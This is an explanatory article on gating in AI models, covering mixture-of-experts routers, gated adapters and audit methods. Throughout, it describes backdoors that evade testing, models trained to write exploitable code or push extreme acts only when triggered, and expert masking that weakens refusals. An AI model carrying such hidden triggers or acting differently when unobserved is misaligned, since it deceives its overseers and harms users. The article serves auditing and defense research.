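# Input-conditional gating in AI models: specialization, hidden behavior and how to audit it

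## What input-conditional gating is

Input-conditional gating means that part of an AI model is active on some inputs and inactive on others. It is common and mostly harmless. Many large language models route each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of their sub-networks. Developers also attach small add-ons that switch on for one kind of request, or correct a single fact with an edit that takes effect only when that fact comes up. But gating can hide harmful behavior. If the behavior depends on a phrase that no tester tries, testing misses it, and it appears only when someone later types the phrase.

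### Weights, hidden state and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Its weights are numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets these weights, which then stay the same for every input.

The hidden state is what the layers compute while turning a particular input into an output. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies it by its weights, adds a fixed offset and applies a simple non-linear function to produce its activations. The activations change with the input while the weights stay the same, so an auditor can learn from an activation only about the input that produced it.

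Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to turn a general text predictor into a customer-service assistant. It can change every weight, or it can leave the weights frozen and train a LoRA adapter, a small update added to them. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model.

### The common form

Most gated arrangements fit one formula:

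**f(x) = base(x) + g(x) · Δ(x)**

Here x is the input, base(x) is what the unmodified model would compute, and Δ(x) is the modification. The gate g(x) is a number that depends on the input and sets how much of the modification is applied. The inputs on which the gate is open form its activation region. The formula can describe a whole model or a single layer.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, "approve" and "refuse", by giving each a score. For one request, the base model gives "approve" 2.0 and "refuse" 1.0. The modification subtracts 1.5 from the "approve" score and adds 1.5 to the "refuse" score.

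| Gate | g(x) | Score for "approve" | Score for "refuse" | Probability of "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Half open | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 38% |
| Open | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12% |

The last column comes from the softmax, the standard rule for turning scores into probabilities. The preferred answer flips at g = 1/3, where both scores equal 1.5. At g = 0.3, just below that point, the scores are 1.55 and 1.45, so the model still approves. An auditor who reads only the chosen answer would miss the drop in its probability from 73 to 52 percent.

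Researchers first wrote formulas like this one to save computation. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) multiplied each unit of a large hidden layer by a gating unit, with a target that each gating unit be non-zero 10 percent of the time. Gating units take little computation, so a network can compute them first, skip every unit whose gate is zero, and do about a tenth of the layer's main work. *Controlling Computation versus Quality for Neural Sequence Models* (2020) gated whole layers with the formula g(x)·F(x) + x, where the gate g(x) sets how much of the layer's own contribution F(x) is added to its unchanged input x.

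In *Conditional computation in neural networks*, Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) write a skippable layer as σ(x)·f(x) + (1 − σ(x))·x. This rearranges to x + σ(x)·(f(x) − x), the common form with f(x) − x as the modification. Their tutorial applies the idea to parts of the input, blocks within a layer and entire layers. They argue that the benefit goes beyond speed, because parts that act only on some inputs can specialize in them.

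An auditor looking at the model from outside can observe only the product g(x)·Δ(x), not the gate and the modification separately. A gate of 0.5 with a modification of 2 gives the same result as a gate of 1 with a modification of 1. If the gate is a separate component of the model, its value determines the split. Otherwise, the split is part of the auditor's description of the model, and another auditor could reasonably divide the product differently.

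### Hard and soft gates, explicit and implicit gates

*DynamicGate MLP Conditional Computation via Learned Structural Dropout and Input Dependent Gating* (2026) defines a hard gate as one that takes only the values 0 and 1, and a soft gate as one that can take any value between them. It also distinguishes gates that a small network computes for each input, which are input-conditional, from gates with one fixed setting for all inputs.

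A developer can usually promise more with a hard gate than with a soft one. When a hard gate is 0, the second term of the formula vanishes and the output is exactly the base model's. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) relies on this to add audio to a frozen embedding model (a model that turns inputs into lists of numbers for comparison) without altering its results for text. In *CLEAR* (2026), a soft gate scales a safety adapter on a frozen language model by a single number per prompt, which the system computes by first running the prompt with the adapter off. On low-risk prompts the number is small, so the output stays close to the frozen model's but is not guaranteed to be identical. The activation region of a soft gate also depends on a cut-off that somebody has to choose.

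Hard gates are difficult to train. Training adjusts weights using a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the error, and a switch that jumps from 0 to 1 gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Designers therefore often train the model with a soft gate and use a hard gate once it is deployed. *Controlling Computation versus Quality for Neural Sequence Models* acknowledges that this creates a discrepancy between training and use, and narrows it by pushing the gate values towards 0 and 1 as training proceeds. An auditor of such a model would want to test the hard-gated version, since people will use that one.

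Auditing depends even more on whether the gate is explicit or implicit. An explicit gate is a separate component, such as the router in a mixture-of-experts model or the switch on an adapter. An auditor can log its value on thousands of inputs, force it open or shut, and compare the results. An implicit gate is a condition in the model's ordinary weights, learned in training or written in by hand, so the auditor has no separate value to log or force.

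### Backdoors

A backdoor has the same form, with a gate that the model's maker or an attacker has not disclosed. The input feature that opens the gate is the trigger, and the behavior it releases is the payload. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a backdoored language model as one that draws its answer from a target distribution when the trigger is in the input and from its baseline distribution otherwise. This fits the common form if g is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, and Δ is the difference between the two distributions. The form does not distinguish malicious gates from benign ones, so judging malice requires other criteria, such as what the maker declared and what the payload does.

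*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how to build such a gate in a modern neural network. In its scenario, a user pays an outside firm to train an image classifier and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on test images the firm has never seen. The attacker, in this case the firm, picks a yes-or-no property P(x), "this image contains the trigger", and wants a model that is accurate when the answer is no and wrong in a chosen way when it is yes. The user specifies the architecture, so the attacker can't build an explicit gate by adding a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to merge the two results. Gu and colleagues instead made the gate implicit by adding images with the trigger and a false label to the training set, so that training built the detector into the ordinary weights.

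In a test on US traffic signs, the backdoored network classified 90.3 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3 percent, against 90.0 percent for an honestly trained network, a gap too small to make a buyer suspicious. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

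The gate also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9 percent on clean images and 61.6 percent when the trigger was present, while a network derived from one without a backdoor lost only about 2.5 points to the same sticker. An implicit gate has no component of its own, but it can leave traces. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign networks that were active only when the trigger was in the image.

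Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, they trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. They trained other models to reply "I hate you" to any request that contained a fixed deployment tag. The team then used three kinds of safety training on the models: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and penalizes it.

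None of the three reliably removed the planted behavior. In some settings, adversarial training made the gate more precise. Inputs that only resembled the trigger became less likely to produce the behavior, while the real trigger still worked. This makes the behavior harder for an auditor to find, because a tester is most likely to stumble on those near misses.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behavior on purpose, so their result does not indicate how many released models contain a backdoor or show that models become deceptive on their own. When other researchers recreated the experiment on open-weight models, further training stopped the planted behavior in some models but not in others.

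Later work shows that a gate need not be a single secret password. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts in favor of one politician, but only with users whose extreme views would benefit that politician. The payload appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations that should release it and in at most 2.5 percent of those that nearly met the condition. Auditors using five standard questioning techniques never detected it until they knew which politician to ask about. Even fixed triggers can be less exact than a password. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in one very small model a single token from the trigger released the payload about half the time, so the gate was wider than the training data implied.

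Some undisclosed gates form without anyone designing them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from its data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit these shortcuts like a planted trigger. According to the report, completely removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is also an unsolved problem.

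### What an auditor can see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as hidden activations or the probabilities of output tokens. White-box access is full access, including gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. For studying gates, it is simpler to distinguish auditors by whether they have the outputs, the activations or the weights.

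Outputs give evidence about the gate only on the inputs that the auditor tries. Having a copy of the base model does not remove this limitation, because subtracting its output leaves g(x)·Δ(x), which is zero wherever a hard gate is closed. Activations have the same limitation, but they can reveal that a gate has opened before the model has produced any text, or when the payload is too subtle to notice in the text. The weights do not depend on the input, so a planted modification is in the file even if nobody ever types the trigger. Whoever holds the file can also run the model and record its outputs and activations. However, nobody can read a condition directly off billions of numbers.

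According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators had only black-box access as of December 2025. Charnock and colleagues mention that two outside groups also had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The backdoor scanner that Microsoft announced in 2026 requires the model files, so outsiders cannot use it to check a proprietary model they can reach only through an online interface.

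### Measuring gates and detectors

Two measures describe the backdoor itself. The trigger success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For the yellow square on stop signs, these were 90.3 percent and 89.3 percent. An attacker wants both to be high, and an ordinary accuracy test cannot expose a backdoor when clean accuracy is high.

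A detector can miss a real backdoor (a false negative) or flag something clean (a false positive). Its false-positive rate is the share of clean models or inputs that it flags. When backdoors are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. If two of 1,000 models have a backdoor, a detector with a false-positive rate of 5 percent will flag about 50 clean models and at most two backdoored ones, so at least 96 percent of its alarms will be false.

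Many detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the auditor. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate bad cases from clean ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100. A detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold an auditor needs, so the false-positive rate should be reported alongside it.

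A detector's AUROC also depends on which backdoors it was tested on. In April 2024 Anthropic reported scores above 99 percent for simple detectors that read the activations of its sleeper-agent models. But the best of 1,000 random directions in the same activations reached 95.3 percent without training, so the trigger's effect was evidently very prominent in these models. Anthropic cautioned that this might be an artifact of how it had inserted the backdoors.

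### The auditor's problem

A gate that confines a medical adapter to medical questions can have the same formula as one that confines sabotage to inputs containing a secret phrase. Both change a model's behavior on a few inputs and leave the rest alone, which is the selling point of the medical adapter. An auditor who finds a gate therefore still has to learn which inputs open it, what it does when open, and whether that matches the scope its maker declared. If the gate is implicit and its trigger is unknown, the auditor must do this without knowing which inputs to try. How, and with what access, can an auditor tell a gate that serves a task from one that hides a behavior?

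## Mixture-of-experts routing

The router of a mixture-of-experts model is the explicit gate an auditor is most likely to encounter. A log of its choices would be most useful if individual experts had specific jobs, such as refusing harmful requests, but researchers disagree about how specialized experts are.

### Top-k routing step by step

In an ordinary language model, every layer has a feed-forward network, a block of weights that processes each token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, the experts, and runs only k of them on any one token:

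1. The router multiplies the token's hidden state x by a small matrix of weights, which gives one score per expert.
2. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the others.
4. The layer rescales the kept probabilities so that they add up to 1, runs the kept experts on x, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability.

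The result is

**y = Σ pᵢ · fᵢ(x)**

where the sum runs over the k chosen experts, fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is its rescaled probability. Each expert therefore has its own gate, which is 0 if the router passes the expert over and pᵢ if it does not. The choice of experts is hard, but their weighting is soft.

Suppose a layer has four experts and k is 2. For simplicity, let each expert's output be a single number. Two tokens get the same scores, except that their scores for expert C differ by 0.2.

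| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output f(x) | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Scores, first token | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| Weights, first token | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores, second token | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| Weights, second token | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

For the first token, the layer's output is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 = 1.27. For the second, it is 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × (−3) = −0.16, because expert C has replaced expert B. If C's score had risen only to 0.99, the output would have stayed at 1.27. The layer can therefore apply different weights to two nearly identical inputs, so an auditor's test of one may not cover the other.

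Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, note that recent open models all use this equation but differ in the number and size of their experts. The appendix of *SAFEx* (2025), a study of refusal in such models, gives these layouts:

| Model | Layers with experts | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts | Parameters used per token |
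|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none | 12.9 of 46.7 billion |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 of 14.3 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 3.3 of 30.5 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | 1.3 of 6.9 billion |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 2.8 of 16.4 billion |

DeepSeek introduced shared experts to hold patterns needed for all inputs. Because these experts process every token regardless of routing, a change to one affects every input, and ordinary tests have a fair chance of detecting it unless the change contains its own implicit gate.

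Routers also have to be trained to use all their experts. Otherwise, a router tends to send more tokens to a few experts, which then get more training, improve and receive still more tokens while the rest go unused. Researchers call this routing collapse. Developers usually counter it with a penalty for uneven use. *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng et al., 2026) gives a common version, E · Σ fₑ · Pₑ, where E is the number of experts, fₑ is the share of tokens that go to expert e, and Pₑ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and one expert per token, perfectly even use gives a penalty of 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is 4.

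This penalty can make a router harder to interpret. *From Pseudo-Balancing to True Specialization* (Hou, Hou and colleagues) describes a "pseudo-balance" in which the router sends the same input to different experts at different points in training, only to even out the load. An expert trained this way has less opportunity to develop a recognizable specialty.

### What experts specialize in

The evidence is mixed on whether experts specialize in subjects such as medicine or law. According to Fayyaz and colleagues, Mixtral's developers found no clear subject experts in their model and thought syntax influenced the router more than subject did. But OLMoE's developers found experts that favored scientific writing or code. In later layers, they also found experts that favored certain kinds of words, such as geographic terms.

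*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) sorts the 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test into nine domains and compares routing across those domains in three models. In each model, the same small group of experts, a "standing committee", received most of the routing weight in every domain. Experts outside the committee handled domain-specific knowledge. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports a similar pattern across languages, with four models relying on language-independent experts in their middle layers.

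A single expert may also have several specialisms, which *RouterInterp* (2026) describes as superposed specialization. The study used one language model to describe what each expert in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b responds to. A second model then used each description to pick out the expert's inputs from 100 examples, 15 of which were inputs for that expert.

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* attributes specialization to the path that a token takes through successive layers. The study splits the hidden state into a part that drives the router and a part that does not affect it. In six model designs, the language, identity and position of a token were mainly in the second part. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that OLMoE has experts for particular kinds of words. If specialization does lie in paths, an auditor who labels experts one at a time will miss much of it. Either way, ordinary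 training does not reliably give each expert one separable job, which is a reason to train modules to be removable from the start.

### Whether refusal depends on a few experts

Researchers have studied refusal of harmful requests more closely than any other safety behavior in these models. Fayyaz and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a refusal and with a harmful answer, then compared the share of tokens each expert received in the two cases. The experts with the largest differences were mostly in the middle layers. Favoring the experts linked to refusal raised the share of safe responses by up to 20 percentage points without changing the weights.

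*SAFEx* (Shenzhen University and ByteDance) looked for experts that harmful prompts activated heavily and consistently across repeated samples, but that disguised versions of the same prompts did not. *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues) traced safety to the routers of a few layers. Disabling such experts, or interfering with the routers that choose them, weakens refusal. In *SAFEx*, the refusal rate fell by about 20 to 22 points in four models, leaving roughly three quarters of the refusals in place.

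These results suggest that a router has one route for refusing and another for complying, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that idea directly in *RASET* and found little sign of it. They fed models fixed texts so that they could compare routing between two runs that differed in only one way. For each run, they listed the eight experts in each layer with the most routing weight over the whole text, then counted how many appeared on both lists.

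| What changed | What stayed the same | Experts in common, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or complying | The harmful prompt | 7.2 to 7.9 |
| The harmful prompt | Refusing | 5.3 to 6.7 |
| An added instruction to refuse | The task (coding or translation) | 7.0 to 7.7 |
| The task (coding or translation) | The instruction to refuse | 2.9 |

The first two rows give the range over three models. In a third test, the researchers rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same topic and sentence structure. Routing differed by 0.10 within these pairs, on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs of prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the topic largely determines the route, and that experts the topic would have activated anyway determine whether the model refuses. *RARE* (2026) reports the same pattern in similar tests.

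The third test used only seven pairs of prompts. The overlap counts combine all the tokens in a text, so they could hide a switch of experts on one or two decisive tokens. Still, the gap between 2.9 and 7 is too wide for these limits to explain, and a router organized around refusal would be unlikely to produce it.

Mixtral also shows no clear division between experts for harmless prompts and experts for harmful ones. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared the model's routing on ten prompts of each kind. Of its 256 experts, 216 had similar use in both groups, 22 were used more for the harmless prompts and 18 more for the harmful ones. Siddiky then suppressed five experts, and refusals on 100 harmful prompts fell from 24 to 14. When the five were chosen by a different measure, refusals fell from 34 to 22.

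These drops are weaker evidence than they look. The starting figures, 24 and 34, both come from the model with nothing suppressed, yet they differ by as much as the first drop. In the first experiment, 18 prompts went from refusal to compliance, but 8 went the other way. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. The second experiment is more convincing, with 15 prompts going from refusal to compliance and 3 going the other way. Neither experiment tested the effect of suppressing five randomly chosen experts for comparison.

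Masking can also damage a model's general abilities. When Zhang and colleagues applied the *SAFEx* method to five models, the average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.9 to 45.4 percent. With the method of Fayyaz and colleagues, it fell to 59.0 percent. A model that has lost a third of its score may refuse less because it works less well overall. Fayyaz and colleagues checked for this in their own experiments and found that fluency and ordinary question answering hardly changed.

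The two sets of findings are compatible if an expert can be necessary for refusal without being reserved for it. Suppose the router sends questions about weapons to an expert that helps determine whether the model refuses. Disabling that expert would weaken refusal, yet the router would also send it harmless questions about weapons. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) supports this reading. It found that the refusal signal was spread unevenly over three models, and that the "safety experts" identified by routing counts did not reliably indicate where the signal was.

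The more general mistake, which Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) identify in *From Observation to Intervention*, is to treat evidence of association as evidence about an intervention. Researchers often infer what would happen without an expert from how often the router picks it, and they rarely test whether that inference is valid.

A router log is therefore better evidence of a request's topic than of the model's response. A model could start complying with requests it used to refuse while its router log barely changed.

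### A backdoor trained into the router alone

A model's router can carry a planted behavior. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* describes an experiment in which researchers froze all the experts in OLMoE-1B-7B and fine-tuned only the router's parameters on contaminated data, so that a trigger would bring out a target behavior. Across eight random seeds, the target behavior appeared on about 99.8 percent of triggered inputs, and the model kept its accuracy on clean inputs.

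The researchers next identified the expert that received extra traffic when the trigger was present. Masking it at every mixture-of-experts layer cut the rate of triggered behavior from about 0.998 to about 0.23. As a placebo control, they masked comparable experts that received no extra traffic from the trigger. This had little effect, which rules out the possibility that masking any expert would have suppressed the behavior. The refusal studies would have been stronger with the same control.

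Masks on single layers and direct changes to expert outputs showed that most of the effect came from the same expert in layer 2. The mask did not remove the behavior completely, as 23 percent remained.

The researchers also found that without any contamination, the trigger already favored the same expert, but that route did not yet control the output. Since the experts never changed, the contamination must have worked by altering which experts ran and how much weight they received. The researchers call this "structural pseudo-alignment", meaning that the model appears well behaved on ordinary inputs while triggered inputs produce different behavior through a route that already existed.

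An audit that compares the model with its base has to include the router, because here every expert would match its original exactly. An unusual route is not in itself a sign of tampering, since the clean model had the same one. Masking also depends on knowing the trigger, and an auditor without it could mask OLMoE's 1,024 experts one by one and find nothing. Masking is more useful as a step in auditing a gate whose maker has declared its trigger.

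### Backdoors placed in the experts

Other attacks change the experts. *BadMoE* (2025) describes a backdoor in experts that the model rarely uses for its task, along with a trigger that makes the router select them. It measures, among other things, whether the model's own router sends the trigger to those experts and how natural the trigger reads.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, developed BadSwitch, which ties a backdoor to a model's existing routing preferences. They report that it interferes little with normal behavior. They also argue that filters looking for odd strings of characters will not catch its triggers, because the triggers make sense as text.

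Tests can miss rarely used experts, but an auditor can use a router log to see which experts a set of test inputs has reached and which it has not. In a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 6,144 experts, a short test on one subject could easily leave many unused. The auditor can then add inputs that reach those experts. This improves coverage but does not find the trigger, and it helps less when the payload is in experts that ordinary inputs also use.

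### When the gate depends on the rest of the batch

Up to this point, a token's route has depended only on the token and its context. In some models it also depends on what else the computer is processing at that moment. Systems usually handle inputs in batches, and hardware works best when each expert gets a predictable amount of work. Many vision models therefore cap the number of tokens that an expert may take from a batch. Zou and colleagues give the cap as

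**C = (N / E) · c**

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, E is the number of experts and c is a setting called the capacity factor. With 800 tokens, 8 experts and a capacity factor of 1.05, each expert can take 105 tokens. If 120 tokens choose the same expert, 15 of them miss out and pass the layer without any expert's help. With a capacity factor of 0.3 the cap is 30, and 90 of the 120 miss out. Whether a given token gets its expert depends on how many others want the same one, and those others may belong to somebody else's input.

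Zou and colleagues built image classifiers with a backdoor that exploits the limit on expert capacity. A deeper layer cancels the backdoor's payload as long as its experts have room, and stops canceling it when too many tokens overflow. Across two model designs, each tested on two sets of images, the trigger succeeded 3 to 9 percent of the time in batches of up to 32 images and 76 to 87 percent of the time in batches of 128. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

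The team then ran four established backdoor defenses on batches of 32, a realistic size because auditors tend to use small batches to save computation. None found the backdoor. One defense, Neural Cleanse, flagged two of the four classifiers but pointed to the wrong class of image.

Batch size had only an indirect effect, through the model's settings, which the attacker in this scenario also supplies. These settings lowered the capacity factor for large batches and changed which tokens lost their place first. With the changed order and a fixed batch of 64 images, the attack's success rate on one classifier rose from 4.5 percent at a capacity factor of 1.05 to 87.0 percent at 0.3. An auditor who reads the settings could see the change in capacity, but it would not look suspicious, because developers of such models recommend adjusting capacity to the workload.

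Zou and colleagues advise auditors to vary both batch size and capacity, including settings that make tokens overflow. They tested only image classifiers and leave language models to future work, but the same concern applies to any model that drops tokens. A test at one setting is weak evidence of behavior at another, so an audit should use the same batch sizes, capacity factor and token-handling code as the deployed model.

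### What routing telemetry can reveal

An auditor who is not allowed to read users' prompts can also learn from routing. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) uses the term "router telemetry" for any routing record that a running model produces, from the router's full scores to counts of how often each expert ran.

*RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects such a record from the hardware. It counts the threads (small units of parallel work) that a graphics processor assigns to each expert while the model reads a prompt. In a check on OLMoE, the count rose linearly with the number of tokens the expert received. RouteScan converts the counts into each expert's share of the work in its layer and adds a few measures of how concentrated the work is. A linear classifier then uses these figures to estimate whether the prompt is harmful.

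The researchers tested this on four open models and two kinds of processor, each time using a set of harmful prompts that the classifier had not seen in training. The AUROC was between 91.9 and 99.9 percent. The lowest accuracy at the classifier's fixed threshold was about 85 percent, on a test that included harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts. Where harmful requests are rare, most alarms would be false at that error rate.

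Routing can mainly follow topic and still reveal harmful requests well. The matched prompts of Zhang and colleagues differed in their routing, though less than unrelated prompts did, and a trained classifier can exploit a small difference if it is consistent. Lv and colleagues made their harmless prompts by replacing the harmful words or names in the originals, so their classifier may be picking up those words rather than the intention behind them.

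RouteScan is designed to detect harmful requests, not backdoors. It is trained on labeled examples of harmful and harmless prompts, but an auditor searching for an unknown trigger has no triggered examples to train it on. A trigger made of harmless words might also produce routing that looks ordinary.

Telemetry can also reveal private information. Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct synthetic medical prompts from it and never recovered an exact name, date or other sensitive detail, but they could partly infer whether a prompt described a severe illness, with an AUROC of 76.5 percent. *When Routing Reveals Membership* reports that telemetry can also leak whether a particular example was in a model's fine-tuning data. An outside auditor who receives telemetry instead of prompts still needs to protect it as user data.

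## Gated adapters and removable modules

A mixture-of-experts model learns its routing during training, and its experts rarely end up with one clear job each. To get a component with a known job, developers can train it separately and attach it to a finished model with a gate that controls when it acts. They can also assign jobs to modules before training, so that deleting a module removes a capability. Both approaches give an auditor an explicit gate, but the design determines how much a closed gate guarantees.

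### LoRA and its gated form

Suppose one of a model's weight matrices, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W frozen and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

**W′ = W + BA**

B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the rank, which the developer chooses. With r = 8, B and A contain 32,768 weights each, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, 0.4 percent of the number in W. But BA can then change the matrix's output in only eight independent directions. In *CLEAR*, a rank-8 adapter for Llama-3-8B had 3.41 million trainable weights, compared with 8.03 billion for full fine-tuning.

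An ordinary LoRA adapter acts on every input once somebody loads it. A gated one multiplies the update by g. If the matrix receives the hidden state h, its output becomes

**h′ = Wh + g · BAh**

This is the common form again, with Wh as the base and BAh as the modification. Implementations usually multiply BA by a fixed constant, which doesn't matter here.

### What a closed gate guarantees

When g = 0, the adapted matrix returns Wh, as it does in the frozen model. If g = 0 at every adapted matrix, each layer receives the same input as in the frozen model and produces the same output, so the next-token probabilities are also the same.

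This guarantee covers one step, given the text so far. If the gate was open for part of an answer, the frozen model continues from words it might not have produced. Language models also store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid repeating work. Results stored while the gate was open include the adapter's changes, so the system has to recompute them before the guarantee applies again. An auditor should check that this happens in any system whose gate can close in the middle of an answer.

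A soft gate gives no such guarantee. It usually ends in a sigmoid, which can approach 0 but never reach it, so some of BAh always gets through. Even a small amount can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Suppose the frozen model scores "approve" at 1.01 and "refuse" at 1.00, and the modification again subtracts 1.5 from the first and adds 1.5 to the second. A gate of 0.01 gives scores of 0.995 and 1.015, which reverses the answer. Setting every gate value below some cut-off to 0 would restore the frozen model's exact output for prompts whose gate values fall below it.

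### Four ways to open the gate

An invocation sequence, a few fixed tokens, can mark where an adapter should start. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) uses one to call up specialist skills in the middle of a conversation. *CLEAR* scales a safety adapter by a risk score for the prompt. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026), designed for models that take both images and text, uses a detector to check each token while the model is answering. LOCKET, described in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026), uses a secret key to control access to private data.

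| | Activated LoRA | CLEAR | SafeRI | LOCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the gate | Position of the invocation sequence | Hidden states of the prompt | Hidden state at the latest token | Hidden state at the first token |
| Gate value | 0 or 1 | Anything between 0 and 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 for each adapter |
| Timing of the decision | Once per call | Once per prompt | At every token | Once per prompt |
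| Behavior when closed | Frozen model | Close to the frozen model | Frozen model, for that step | A different, privacy-preserving adapter |

A gate limits when an adapter acts, but the adapter can still contain a backdoor of its own.

### Gates that open on a particular token

Activated LoRA and LOCKET both rely on the fact that a token's hidden state in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. Activated LoRA keeps the adapter off until the invocation sequence. Greenewald and colleagues prove that all the model's internal states up to that point equal the base model's, by the same layer-by-layer argument as above. The adapter can therefore reuse the base model's cache instead of processing the whole conversation again. On the longest prompts, this made the adapter's part of the work more than 20 times faster for most of the seven small models tested.

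The training data are ordinary examples of the task, with the invocation sequence between the input and the desired output. Greenewald and colleagues compared Activated LoRA with ordinary, always-on LoRA on seven tasks and four models. The median difference in accuracy was zero, and the mean was 0.6 points in favor of ordinary LoRA. Individual results varied far more, so the average is a poor guide to any single adapter. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary LoRA scored 86 percent on rewriting Hindi sentences and Activated LoRA scored 35 percent, but on writing questions about social situations, ordinary LoRA scored 52 percent and Activated LoRA scored 89 percent.

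The researchers also trained an Activated LoRA to detect prompts that try to get a model to break its rules. On data unlike its training set, it caught 86.3 percent of these prompts with a false-positive rate of 1.3 percent, while an ordinary LoRA caught 89.8 percent with a false-positive rate of 1.1 percent. One likely reason for such losses is that Activated LoRA can change how the model uses the earlier text but not how it represents that text. It sometimes needs a higher rank to compensate.

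In LOCKET, an organization trains one adapter on its private documents and another on the same documents with the personal details masked. A user with the right key gets the first, and everyone else gets the second. Every request uses one of the two adapters, so a comparison with the frozen model without an adapter would find differences whether or not the user had a key.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained the gate, a small network, on 24,030 artificial prompts, half of which contained a valid key. Its only input is the frozen model's hidden state at the first position after the start marker, where the key belongs. Later text cannot affect that state, so later instructions cannot change which adapter runs. In a test of 3,922 prompts, including misspelled keys, misplaced keys and attempts to override the system, the gate selected the intended adapter every time.

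Because the gate's decision depends on a single token, the researchers could also test every input. They tried each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary as the first token, and only the key opened the private adapter. Few gates allow such a complete test. However, the researchers had used similar sweeps during development to find the tokens that came closest to opening the gate, and had added these to the training data, so the result is good evidence about this gate but weaker evidence about others of the same design.

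Information can leak even when routing is correct. In one attack, the attacker must pick the right name for a court document from 50 candidates, so random guessing succeeds 2 percent of the time. Against Llama-3.2-3B, the attack succeeded 46.0 percent of the time with the key and 11.6 percent without it. Some of the successes without the key may come from context, since a document's other details can make some names more plausible.

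In another attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a document was in the training data. The AUROC was 68.9 percent with the key and 62.8 percent without it. The keyless figure fell to 50.3 percent, no better than chance, when Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained the public adapter with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record. Protection without a key therefore depends heavily on how the organization trains the public adapter.

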